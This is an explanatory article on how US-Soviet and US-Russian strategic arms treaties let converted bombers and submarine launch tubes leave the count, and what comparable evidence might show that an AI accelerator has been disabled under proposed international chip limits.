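# Marks that show a converted weapon or a disabled AI chip has lost its counted capability

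## How does a weapon leave a treaty count, and what would be the equivalent for an AI chip?

Strategic arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers that each side could use to deliver nuclear warheads over long distances. A state above its limit could eliminate an item, by destroying it or damaging it beyond any use, or convert it, so that it lost the ability the treaty counted but remained usable for something else. Conversion worked only if the other side could confirm the change. Researchers have proposed international limits on accelerators, the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. An owner under such a limit might want to disable some chips, keep them for lighter work and have them taken off the count. The owner would then have to prove that the chips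 had lost the counted ability, as a state did with a converted weapon.

### What a limit counts

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty (SALT II) capped each side at a total of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from the start of 1981, according to the text in the National Academies' *SALT II Treaty*. For land and sea forces, it counted launchers (silos and submarine tubes), which are much harder to hide than missiles.

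SALT II counted weapons by type. Once a state had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted, and so did every aircraft of a listed bomber type. Weapons in reserve, in mothballs, under repair or partway through conversion still counted. The treaty exempted by name 177 American launchers for the retired Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were partly dismantled and no longer operational.

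Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), a deployed launcher counted as holding a missile even when it was empty, according to the articles in the US State Department's *START Treaty*. A launcher or bomber counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner eliminated it or removed it from the count through an agreed procedure. The declaring party, the state claiming that an item had lost its counted capability, therefore had to prove the claim. The inspecting party, the state checking the claim, could keep counting the item until it had seen the agreed steps carried out.

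### Why convert, and why the other side needs a mark

States convert weapons because the weapons are expensive and can do other jobs. Under New START, the last of the three treaties, the United States modified dozens of B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, according to *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026), from the defence news site TWZ. The US Navy also sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines, which lowered the launcher count without retiring any submarines. The Soviet Union had a similar interest in 1979, when it was using 31 Myasishchev aircraft, built on a heavy bomber design, as tankers. START later created a category for such aircraft, the "former heavy bomber", which the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* describes as a reconnaissance, tanker or jamming plane with a heavy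 bomber's airframe and no nuclear or other air-to-surface weapons.

Converted aircraft were still subject to some START rules. The treaty limited each side to a combined total of 75 non-nuclear heavy bombers, former heavy bombers and training bombers, and it forbade turning a non-nuclear bomber back into a nuclear one.

A converted B-52 has the same wings, engines and range as a nuclear one, so an observer who sees only the aircraft has no reason to treat it differently, and a rule that counts by type still includes it. A mark is a feature that lets the inspecting party tell the two apart. It may show that the aircraft cannot do the job it was counted for, or it may only show which aircraft the owner has declared.

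Even a mark that shows real incapacity may not show how much time, money, parts and skill it would take to restore the item. For example, a US defence law of December 2024 authorised the Air Force, but did not order it, to make its converted B-52s nuclear-capable again once New START had ended. TWZ describes public disagreement about how costly and complex the work would be. Russia had complained for years that the bomber and submarine conversions were reversible.

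### Satellites and inspectors

SALT II relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, to check the other side without entering its territory. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. The treaty also barred shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification. But a satellite that can photograph an aircraft on an airfield can't show the wiring in its bomb bay. START kept the satellites and added on-site inspection. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases to check declared numbers, confirm conversions and eliminations, and examine the different versions of each bomber at special exhibitions. A converted bomber changed category only when the inspectors had finished or the 20 days allowed for their inspection had run out. Inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections in START's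 first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that borrows heavily from arms control.

### The three treaties

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Main limits on each side | Language for telling items apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
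| SALT II | 1979 | Never ratified | 2,400 launchers, bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, then 2,250 | "Functionally related observable differences" |
| START | 1991 | 1994 to 2009 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | "Distinguishable" items, "distinguishing features" |
| New START | 2010 | 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers; 1,550 warheads | "Distinguishing features" |

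SALT II and START set substantively different standards, though writers on arms control often use the SALT II phrase, "functionally related observable difference" (FROD), for all three treaties. A FROD had to indicate whether an aircraft could perform the counted mission, and national technical means had to be able to verify it. START's term, "distinguishable", covered both functional and external differences, and inspectors could settle the matter up close where remote observation left doubt.

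New START loosened the procedures further. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes its conversion and elimination rules as "far less demanding" than START's. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) records that when the treaty expired in February 2026, no legally binding limit on either arsenal remained and the two sides were not negotiating a new one.

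### What is inside an accelerator

An inspector can learn to recognise the few pieces of equipment that give a bomber its counted capability, but an accelerator's counted capability depends on several parts working together, most of them sealed inside one palm-sized package. Nvidia's H100 is a good example. It was introduced in 2022 and is no longer the newest design, but researchers still use it as the unit for counting computing capacity.

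Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak rate, which gives an H100 roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 27 years. A thousand chips would take around ten days if they could share the work perfectly.

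The **computing die** does this arithmetic and sets the chip's maximum rate. It is a piece of silicon with many identical blocks of circuits that multiply grids of numbers. Because the blocks are identical, switching some off slows the chip roughly in proportion and leaves the others working.

**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) sits in stacks beside the die and holds the numbers the die is working on. Training a model needs far more of it than running the finished model does. With Adam, a widely used method for updating parameters, a training run commonly holds about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, its latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte H100s before counting any intermediate results. Running the same model at two bytes per parameter takes 140 gigabytes, which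 fits on two H100s. The H100's memory also delivers more than three terabytes a second, and if it were much slower, the arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time.

The die and the memory sit together on a silicon base, called an interposer, whose wiring is far finer than that of an ordinary circuit board. Its thousands of short connections make the memory fast. Very few companies can make this memory or join it to the die. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) name three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They also find that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to die. Anyone putting memory back into a stripped package would need comparable equipment and skill.

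**Links to other chips** let many accelerators train a large model together. The chips divide the model or the data and must exchange partial results, often several times within a single training step. An H100's dedicated links to neighbouring accelerators carry 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as its general-purpose connection to the host computer. Network adapters connect one server to the next. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification lists high bandwidth between chips among the traits that distinguish large-scale training, and notes that enforced limits on that bandwidth could restrict such training. A chip without its fast links can still run a model that fits in its own memory.

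The **board** underneath supplies power, up to 700 watts for an H100, and provides the connectors and the mounting for a cooler. It does none of the arithmetic, but the package cannot run without it. **Firmware** is the low-level software that starts the chip, sets its clock speed and power limit, and controls which functions other software can reach. The manufacturer can replace it with an update. **Fuses** are tiny elements on the die that the manufacturer can program once and never reset. They store settings such as the chip's identity and which blocks are switched off. Chipmakers routinely use them to sell partly defective dies as slower products.

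An accelerator with half its blocks fused off looks the same from the outside as a complete one. It resembles the converted bomber in this respect, but remote sensing helps even less. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), but that detection might fail below that size. Even when a satellite can find the building, evidence about the chips inside has to come from inspectors, test equipment or the chips themselves.

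### Limits on chips, so far only proposed

No treaty in force caps AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find that only two would limit chip production. Five would limit the speed of communication between chips, and two would limit the rate or precision of their arithmetic. These restrictions on what a chip can do come closest to conversion, but they are meant for chips that stay under supervision, and restricting a chip does not remove it from a count.

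The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed about what happens to individual chips. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. States would have 120 days to locate and register these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach that total, which is part of the reason for the 16-chip threshold.

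An owner facing rules like these would have good reasons to disable chips rather than destroy them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so destroying 10,000 would have meant losing roughly $300 million of equipment. A weakened chip could still run existing models, train small ones, or do scientific computing and graphics work. Scher and colleagues want to preserve much of this activity, so their draft exempts training runs below 10²² operations from oversight and allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If a disabled chip could also leave the register, its owner would avoid inspections and restrictions on where to keep it.

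The other side would have equally good reasons for suspicion. MIRI points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them. A promise to use a chip only for lighter work therefore proves no more than a promise to load a B-52 only with conventional bombs. An owner might also accept the restrictions because it expects to undo them later.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter on this point than the nuclear treaties were. SALT II and START both allowed an item to stop counting by an agreed method short of destruction. Under the draft, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips would count as working chips until the agreement's technical body had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell components without that body's permission. A company with 10,000 disabled accelerators would therefore have to keep housing and declaring all of them as if they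 still worked.

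## What marks did SALT II and START accept on converted bombers?

SALT II counted bombers by type, so every B-52 counted as a heavy bomber by default. An aircraft could be removed from the overall total only if a visible difference showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. An existing heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles needed only to look different from those that had them. START later added inspectors, agreed conversion steps and a limit on the number of converted aircraft, but the parties still had to negotiate over how the United States had glued some metal covers onto its B-1 bombers.

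### Two tests in one treaty

Article II(3) of SALT II named the heavy bombers of the day: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. It also covered future types that could do the same job at least as well, and any type of bomber equipped for air-launched ballistic missiles or for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, let a bomber attack from far away.

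SALT II's exceptions are in the Fourth Agreed Statement, an interpretive text that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed alongside the treaty. In the version that the National Academies reprint, an aircraft of a heavy bomber type is not counted if its functionally related observable differences show that it cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission. The First Common Understanding allows the two sides to use "cooperative measures" to help verify those differences by national technical means.

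A bomber leaving the cruise-missile category had to meet the same strict test, but bombers of the four named types could leave on the basis of "externally observable differences" from the versions equipped for cruise missiles. A parallel exception covered air-launched ballistic missiles.

| | Functionally related observable difference | Externally observable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed it | Any aircraft leaving the heavy bomber category; bombers of other types leaving the cruise-missile category | B-52s, B-1s, Tu-95s and Myasishchevs leaving the cruise-missile category |
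| What it had to show | The aircraft cannot perform the counted mission | The aircraft is a different version from the cruise-missile carriers |
| Link to capability | Required | None required |
| What the aircraft could escape | The overall total | A sub-limit only |

Replacing a bomb bay with a fixed fuel tank, for example, might meet the strict test if a satellite could see the change. An oddly shaped fairing on the fuselage would meet the looser test, even though it didn't affect what the aircraft could carry. The looser test also let the owner choose which version to mark, so it could put the fairing on the cruise-missile carriers and leave the rest of the fleet unchanged. Under the strict test, the difference had to be on the aircraft for which the owner claimed the exemption.

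The agreed statements don't explain why existing bombers got the easier test, but the treaty's limits suggest a reason. Within the overall total, Article V of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (The American Presidency Project) set a combined limit of 1,320 on multiple-warhead missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Suppose the United States had 100 B-52s and equipped 60 of them for cruise missiles. All 100 would count toward the overall total whatever they looked like. The mark would affect only whether 60 or 100 counted toward the 1,320.

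A false mark on a B-52 could therefore hide cruise missiles but not the bomber itself. That would still have helped a cheat, since the treaty allowed an average of 28 such missiles per bomber. A false mark on a tanker would have been worse, because the aircraft would also have dropped out of the overall total.

The easier test applied only to the types the treaty named. A future heavy bomber would have needed a functional difference even to leave the cruise-missile category, perhaps because designers can build such a difference into a new aircraft, whereas the B-52s were already flying.

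### Tankers, patrol aircraft and missile launchers

The Soviet Union's 31 Myasishchev tankers had to meet the strict test because they belonged to a listed bomber type. The Soviet Union promised to give them functionally related observable differences of its own choosing within six months of SALT II's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never applied. According to an agreed statement on the Federation of American Scientists' website, START later classed aircraft of this type as former heavy bombers, except for some that the Soviet Union had rebuilt to carry oversized cargo.

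The Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting relative of the Tu-95, needed no mark. The Fifth Agreed Statement declared that in its "current configuration" it was a different type of aircraft. The Soviet Union could keep improving it for hunting submarines, and the two sides agreed that the exemption set no precedent. No listed feature distinguished a Tu-142 from a bomber, so the United States had nothing specific to check if the configuration changed.

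By 1991, a similar exemption required far more evidence. The Soviet Union wanted START to leave out 37 Tu-95RTs maritime patrol aircraft (NATO's Bear D). Its proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991), said the aircraft had no bomb bays, no external beams for carrying bombs or missiles, and no equipment to control such weapons. They also had extra radar housings under the fuselage and on its sides. The Soviet Union agreed to supply photographs and exhibit one aircraft within 240 days of signature, and to show the other 36 on request at two airfields. It had to keep them away from bomber bases. Any new Tu-95RTs would count as a former heavy bomber and be open to inspection.

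SALT II applied the looser, external test to missile launchers too. Its sub-limits treated launchers of missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets differently from launchers of single-warhead missiles. Any multiple-warhead launchers built, converted or significantly altered after the treaty took effect therefore had to have externally observable design features that distinguished them from single-warhead launchers. The rule covered conversions in both directions and applied to submarines, but it did not require changes to work already under way. At two Soviet missile fields, around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties counted every launcher under the multiple-warhead limits instead of relying on marks.

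### What START asked for

START assigned a different number of warheads to each kind of bomber. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. A bomber equipped for other nuclear weapons counted as one, however many it could carry. Bombers equipped only for non-nuclear weapons counted as none.

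Under START, as in SALT II, one aircraft could determine how the rest of its type counted. In the treaty articles published by the US State Department, if any bomber of a type is a cruise-missile carrier, every bomber of that type counts as one, except those that lack the equipment and are distinguishable from those that have it. The same article requires five categories to be distinguishable from one another: cruise-missile bombers, other nuclear bombers, non-nuclear bombers, training bombers and former heavy bombers. The parties declared the distinguishing features in a shared database and showed them to inspectors at the exhibitions.

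A bomber changed category by going through set procedures. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996) lays out three levels of work:

- To give up long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the owner had to modify the weapons bays so that they could not carry them. It also had to remove or modify the external joints for the missiles and for their pylons, the mounts that hold weapons under an aircraft.
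- To become a non-nuclear bomber, the aircraft had to lose the ability to carry any nuclear weapon, in its bays or on its external joints.
- To become a training or former heavy bomber, it had to lose the ability to carry any air-to-surface weapon at all.

The protocol specified the result but left the method to the owner. It didn't specify how thick a plate should be or whether a bolt was good enough. Inspectors could still judge the work, because the owner could not fly the bomber after conversion and had to move it straight to a viewing site and leave it there until the inspection period ended.

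Other rules made a secret reversal harder. Nuclear and non-nuclear bombers could not share a base, and nuclear weapons stores had to be at least 100 kilometres from non-nuclear bomber bases. Either side could ask the other to move all the movable bombers at a chosen base into the open within 12 hours. Satellites could then count the aircraft, and inspectors could check the details on a later visit. Each side could make seven such requests a year, for bombers and mobile missiles combined.

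START's separate ceiling of 75 on non-nuclear, training and former heavy bombers limited the damage if these measures failed. Seventy-five American aircraft secretly restored to carrying cruise missiles would count as 750 warheads under the treaty's rules, one-eighth of its 6,000 limit. Without the ceiling, a state could have converted a much larger fleet and kept it in reserve.

START also banned most reversals. Non-nuclear bombers could not be returned to nuclear roles, and a bomber that had given up long-range nuclear cruise missiles could not get them back. A nuclear bomber that had never been equipped to carry these missiles, such as the B-1, could still be equipped for them, but it would then be counted differently.

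### START II allowed a bomber to come back

START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993 but never brought into force, was much less strict. According to *START II Treaty*, the text published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, each side could "reorient" up to 100 nuclear bombers to a conventional role without any conversion procedures. Only bombers that had never counted as cruise-missile carriers under START were eligible. Reoriented bombers would no longer count toward START II's warhead total, although START's rules still applied to them.

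Each reoriented bomber had to differ from the nuclear version in a way that both satellites and inspectors could see. The difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could carry. The treaty relied instead on restrictions on use. The owner had to keep these bombers at separate bases at least 100 kilometres from nuclear weapons stores, fly them only on non-nuclear missions and stop their crews from training for nuclear ones.

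The owner could also return a bomber to its nuclear role after giving 90 days' notice, but could not reorient that aircraft a second time. A returned bomber needed another visible difference to distinguish it from bombers still in the conventional role and from those that had never left the nuclear one. The mark therefore showed the aircraft's history as well as its current status. This resembled SALT II's looser test, except that the aircraft left the main warhead count altogether. START II could allow this because the exemption did not depend on the bombers losing their nuclear capability. The treaty relied instead on a cap on their number and the 90 days' notice of any open return.

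### The B-1 and its covers

The B-1 posed a problem under START because the United States had tested two of them with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, though it had never deployed a B-1 that carried such missiles. If the deployed B-1s were indistinguishable from the two test aircraft, they might have counted as cruise-missile carriers, at ten warheads each instead of one.

On 31 July 1991, the day they signed START, the two sides exchanged letters about the B-1, signed by Linton Brooks for the United States and Youri Nazarkin for the Soviet Union. The letters were legally binding but separate from the treaty, and they relied on two physical differences. A movable wall, or bulkhead, inside the deployed B-1's weapons bay stayed in its original position, which made the bay too short for the missiles. The United States would also cover the joints for attaching external pylons "using a process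 equivalent to welding". It could leave two uncovered because mechanics used them to jack up the aircraft.

START's database added a third feature, so the full list for the deployed B-1 was:

- **Antenna:** it had no large vertical blade antenna on top of the fuselage near the middle of the wing.
- **Pylon joints:** covers closed five or seven joints on each side of the fuselage, leaving one more on each side for jacking.
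- **Bulkhead:** the wall between the forward and intermediate bays had not moved, and the bay doors were all 4.56 metres long.

In SALT II's terms, the bulkhead and covers were functional differences, because an aircraft with both in place had nowhere to put a long-range cruise missile. The antenna only distinguished one version from another. Although it was the easiest of the three to see from above, the letters relied on the bulkhead and covers.

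The letters also required the United States to keep the tools for reversing the work away from the bases of the deployed B-1s. These tools were the special equipment for moving the bulkhead, the equipment for loading cruise-missile pylons, the pylons themselves, and the rotary launchers for cruise missiles. All deployed B-1s were open to inspection in the treaty's first months, and the United States agreed to exhibit one of the two test aircraft for comparison.

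The B-1 had room for 22 cruise missiles, 14 outside and eight inside, but START allowed no more than 20 on an American bomber. The parties agreed to ignore two extra sets of joints, for which no pylons existed, as long as their covers stayed on. This agreement would still apply if the United States later converted the B-1 to carry cruise missiles.

In February 1991 an American official told the Soviet negotiators that reversing these changes, by moving the bulkhead and restoring the joints, would take about 11.5 to 13.5 days per aircraft, according to the US government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*. The official gave the figure for information only, without any commitment. At that rate, a depot working on one B-1 at a time could convert roughly 27 to 32 a year. The commentary argues that the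 ban on equipment at the bases would force the work into depots, where the other side would easily notice a large programme.

The Soviet Union accepted marks that a repair crew could undo in about two weeks. The stakes were limited, because a deployed B-1 still counted as one bomber and one warhead, and the marks only kept it out of a category that counted more warheads per bomber. Under the supporting rules, restoring a whole fleet would also take time and involve visible movements of aircraft.

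The United States replaced the covers, and by 2004 the parties needed a separate agreement on whether the new ones qualified, because START had never defined "a process equivalent to welding". The American statement that settled the issue appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004). START set up the JCIC, or Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, to resolve such questions.

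According to the statement, technicians took off the oblong covers and removed the fasteners. They applied metal epoxy, a strong glue, to each cover and to its place on the aircraft, pressed the two together and added rivets. For the circular covers, they used the same epoxy with bolts. They then painted the covers. The parties agreed that these steps together were a process equivalent to welding.

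The settlement also let inspectors examine the whole B-1 fleet. Within 30 days, the United States had to send the other parties a schedule for inspecting every B-1 present at each B-1 base. The inspections would start within 60 days of the schedule's arrival, take no more than 90 days and not count against the visits the treaty already allowed. At each base, American staff would first explain how they had replaced the covers. They would also identify any absent aircraft and explain why it was away, and inspectors could examine it on a later visit. The United States had to give advance notice before modifying the covers again, unless flight safety required immediate work.

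An inspector looking at a converted B-1 would see painted oblong and circular covers but not the glue that made them hard to remove, so confidence in the bond depended partly on the American explanation. The settlement addressed this by stating exactly what inspectors should expect to see and linking it to a described process. The United States added that it regarded the B-1 as a non-nuclear bomber and had no plans to return it to a nuclear role. If it ever restored the pylon joints, it would do so at a major repair facility.

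Russia continued to complain about the aircraft. In 2010 The Hindu reported that Russia's foreign ministry had published a 13-page list of alleged American violations, apparently in reply to American accusations against Russia. The list included the refitting of B-1s to carry conventional weapons.

### How the B-1B left the count

START kept counting B-1s after the Air Force had given them a purely conventional role. In April 2010 James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the US Senate that the old treaty had counted "phantom" delivery vehicles, including the B-1, and that New START would stop counting such aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. New START's main limits did not cover bombers converted to non-nuclear weapons, and the new treaty had no equivalent of START's ceiling of 75.

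New START's First Agreed Statement provided for an exhibition of the B-1B, the deployed version of the B-1. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, available from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the parties would then record the aircraft's distinguishing features in the database section for non-nuclear bombers instead of the section for nuclear ones. These features placed the B-1B outside the treaty's limits, so the other side had more to lose if they were misleading than it had under START, when the B-1B's marks only reduced the number of warheads counted for each aircraft.

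New START also gave owners more freedom over the kind of work that had caused the dispute. START had required them to remove or modify "external attachment joints". New START's wording was "external attachments", which let an owner alter other parts of the mounting and leave the joint alone. The converted bomber still had to be incapable of using nuclear weapons, and inspectors had 30 days to examine it.

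### When the aircraft had to be cut up

Elimination avoided most of these arguments by leaving no usable aircraft. Under START the owner had to cut off a bomber's tail, separate the wings and cut the remaining fuselage in two where the wings had joined it. The cuts through the tail and fuselage had to be "at a location obviously not an assembly joint". Factories join large sections of an aircraft at these joints, so a crew might be able to reassemble a bomber separated only there. The bomber stopped counting as soon as the tail came off, but the owner had 60 days to finish the other cuts. The wreckage then stayed visible to satellites for another 90 days, unless inspectors confirmed the elimination sooner.

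START let an owner turn up to five bombers into ground trainers by removing a third of each wing or the whole vertical tail fin. A bomber that its owner judged to be beyond repair stayed in the count until the owner eliminated the remains by the agreed procedure. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would require something similar for broken chips.

A procedure written for one bomber design might also not work for another. START's elimination procedure began with the tail section, which the B-2 lacks because it is a flying wing. According to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the parties could not eliminate a bomber without a tail section until the treaty's commission agreed on a suitable procedure.

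Under START, the United States would not let the Soviet Union remove silos for heavy land-based missiles from the count by converting them. A separate exchange of letters required the Soviet Union to eliminate at least 22 of these silos a year until it reached START's limit of 154. According to the American commentary, the purpose was to prevent the Soviet Union from converting silos and later converting them back. START II would have relaxed this by allowing Russia to convert up to 90 of the silos for smaller missiles, with launch canisters no more than 2.5 metres wide.

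New START required only one cut to eliminate a bomber, through a wing, the tail or the fuselage, and again away from any assembly joint. The pieces had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days. This is an example of the less demanding procedures that the Congressional Research Service described, although an aircraft without a tail still plainly cannot fly.

The U.S. Air Force planned to use this method on its old B-52Gs, cutting off their tails so that they would no longer count as deployed heavy bombers. In 2011, 39 of them still counted even though they were out of service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A satellite could confirm the cut, and the two sides didn't need to agree on what counted as welding. The United States converted some of its newer B-52Hs and its Trident launch tubes instead, and Russia objected that the Trident work was reversible, according to Russian Strategic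 Nuclear Forces (2018), a research site on Russia's arsenal.

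## Why did Russia refuse to accept the New START conversions?

The United States met New START's limits partly by converting 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine launch tubes. It removed electronics from the bombers and ejection equipment from the tubes, then told Russia that the bombers could no longer deliver nuclear weapons and the tubes could no longer launch missiles. Russian inspectors could see that parts were missing, but Russia said that it could not confirm the loss of capability and that the United States could put the parts back. The treaty gave each side a right to confirm the other's conversions but did not say who would decide if they disagreed, and the two governments never settled the dispute.

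### What the treaty required

An owner could remove a launcher from New START's main limits by making it incapable of using ballistic missiles, or a bomber by making it incapable of using nuclear weapons. The owner had to do this in such a way "that the other Party can confirm the results of the conversion", in the wording quoted by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. These provisions did not specify how hard the conversion had to be to reverse.

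The protocol gave bomber owners three options: modify all the weapons bays and external pylon attachments, modify all the launcher assemblies (which hold and release the weapons), or use "other procedures" that the owner developed itself.

Owners of submarine tubes had a similar choice. They could reduce a tube's height or diameter until it could no longer hold the smallest submarine missile they deployed, remove parts needed for a launch, or devise another method. But to eliminate a tube or a bomber, they had to follow a procedure listed in the protocol.

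Pavel Podvig, the arms control researcher who writes Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, told a reader that New START lacked specific conversion procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START.

An owner had to announce a conversion at least 30 days ahead and describe its method within five days of starting work. The other side could raise questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for such problems. If the procedures "are ambiguous or do not achieve the goals" of conversion, the owner had to give a demonstration. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, available from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the demonstration could consist of descriptions, diagrams, drawings and photographs, or take place on site if both sides agreed. The owner did not have to delay using its method during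 these discussions, according to the same analysis. A state could therefore convert much of a fleet before answering the first objection.

The owner also had to exhibit the first converted item of each type. After each later conversion, inspectors had 30 days to examine the grounded bomber, or the submarine at its base. The two sides had agreed to keep inspectors out of shipyards because neither side could adequately protect sensitive equipment there, so inspectors would see a finished launch tube but not the work on it.

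Under New START, as under START, versions of a weapon could be distinguished by external or functional differences. The treaty's definition of a "version" of a mobile missile launcher, for example, refers to "external or functional differences". For bombers, the shared database had separate headings for features visible from outside, features under the wings and fuselage, and features of the weapons bay. The B-2A needed no entry because the United States had only one version of it.

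### The bombers

*Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024), a study for the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, reports that the United States announced in April 2014 that it would convert 30 active B-52Hs and 12 in storage. An accident destroyed one bomber before the programme ended, which left 41 conversions. Russia dates the first exhibition to 10 September 2015, and the Air Force finished the conversions by March 2017. The United States then had 66 nuclear bombers (46 B-52Hs and 20 B-2As), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

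The conversion steps are public because Russia described them in a paper it sent to American lawmakers in December 2018. The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt After Accusing U.S.* (2019) quotes the passage. The Air Force removed an interconnection box and a switch that enables the codes for nuclear weapons. It blocked the switch's position with a plate, removed the related cable connectors and capped the loose bundles of wire.

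Podvig did not have the details when he wrote about the dispute in April 2018, but he understood that converting a bomber mainly involved the socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft. Without that connection, the crew could carry the weapon but not arm it.

All the steps in the Russian paper were electrical, and none made the weapons bay smaller or closed off a mounting. The B-1's marks, by contrast, had included a fixed wall that kept out long-range cruise missiles. A physical barrier would have been awkward on the B-52H because its AGM-86 cruise missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Anything that kept out the nuclear version would probably have kept out the conventional one too, and the Air Force wanted to keep using these aircraft for conventional attacks.

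This made the inspectors' job much harder. They could measure a bay and establish that a missile would not fit, but looking at a blocking plate and capped wires would not rule out another route for the signal or a replacement box in a nearby storeroom. Podvig similarly argues that the absence of the equipment is harder to verify than the absence of the socket. To be certain, Russian inspectors might have needed to know how the United States arms its nuclear weapons, which no American government was likely to explain.

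### The launch tubes

A ballistic missile submarine uses gas pressure to push a missile out of its tube before the missile's motor takes over. As Podvig understands it, the United States removed the gas generators that supply this pressure and bolted the tube covers shut. It did this to four tubes on each of 14 submarines, leaving 20 working tubes per submarine.

The Federation of American Scientists' *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (2018) records no reductions in submarine missile tubes until after September 2016, more than five years after the treaty took effect. In one six-month period in 2017, the US Navy deactivated 20 tubes on five submarines, two of which were in dry dock for refuelling. Russia later said that it had been able to inspect the changes on the USS West Virginia.

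A tube without a gas generator cannot launch a Trident missile in the normal way, but it was still large enough to hold one. Reducing the tube's height or diameter, an option in the protocol, would have made it too small for the missile, and an inspector could have checked the change with a tape measure.

Removing the generator also does not work as a rule for every submarine. A reader of Podvig's site pointed out that the tubes for Russia's RSM-54 missile have no gas generators. Podvig answered that Russia would have to remove something else, under the option that let owners devise their own procedure. The two sides would then have had to argue about which parts of that design were essential.

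### Fins on the bombers that still counted

The United States also made the two kinds of B-52H look different from the outside. Nuclear-capable aircraft have a small horizontal fin, about 30 centimetres long, on each side of the rear fuselage, while converted aircraft have no such fins. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists nicknamed them "New START fins". They are reportedly antennas from old radar-jamming equipment, and they no longer do anything.

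The aircraft that stayed in the count have the fins, so a converted bomber can be recognised by their absence. SALT II's looser test had also allowed a missing feature to identify a converted bomber, but only to move it out of a sub-limit, whereas a converted B-52H left all of New START's main limits.

Scappatura and Tanter describe the fins as a non-functional difference and distinguish them from the functional changes in the weapons bay, pylons and launcher assemblies. A missing fin doesn't make a bomber non-nuclear. The United States was using it to tell Russia that technicians had made the changes inside. Scappatura and Tanter list three things that Russia had to accept before it could rely on that signal:

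- the mechanical and electronic changes in the exhibited aircraft really did remove its nuclear capability;
- the Air Force had made the same changes in all the other converted aircraft;
- the absence of fins reliably identified an aircraft that had undergone those changes.

Anyone can check which aircraft have fins. Scappatura and Tanter sorted the active fleet into nuclear and conventional bombers using dated public photographs and the serial numbers on the aircraft. They rated their confidence "high" for all but one of the 76 bombers. Their results show the fins were easy to read and matched the declared numbers. The results cannot show that the switch and box are missing from a particular bomber, because the photographs were taken from outside and the fins have no connection to the wiring.

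Russia objected to the internal changes. In its 2018 paper, it said inspectors were "unable to verify" that the American procedures met the treaty's requirement. Scappatura and Tanter take this to refer to electronic parts of the launcher assemblies. In a later paper, they suggest that the treaty's verification rules gave inspectors no way to assess how certain electronics in the weapons bay worked. Inspectors at an exhibition could see the altered parts without being allowed to test whether the alterations had the claimed effect.

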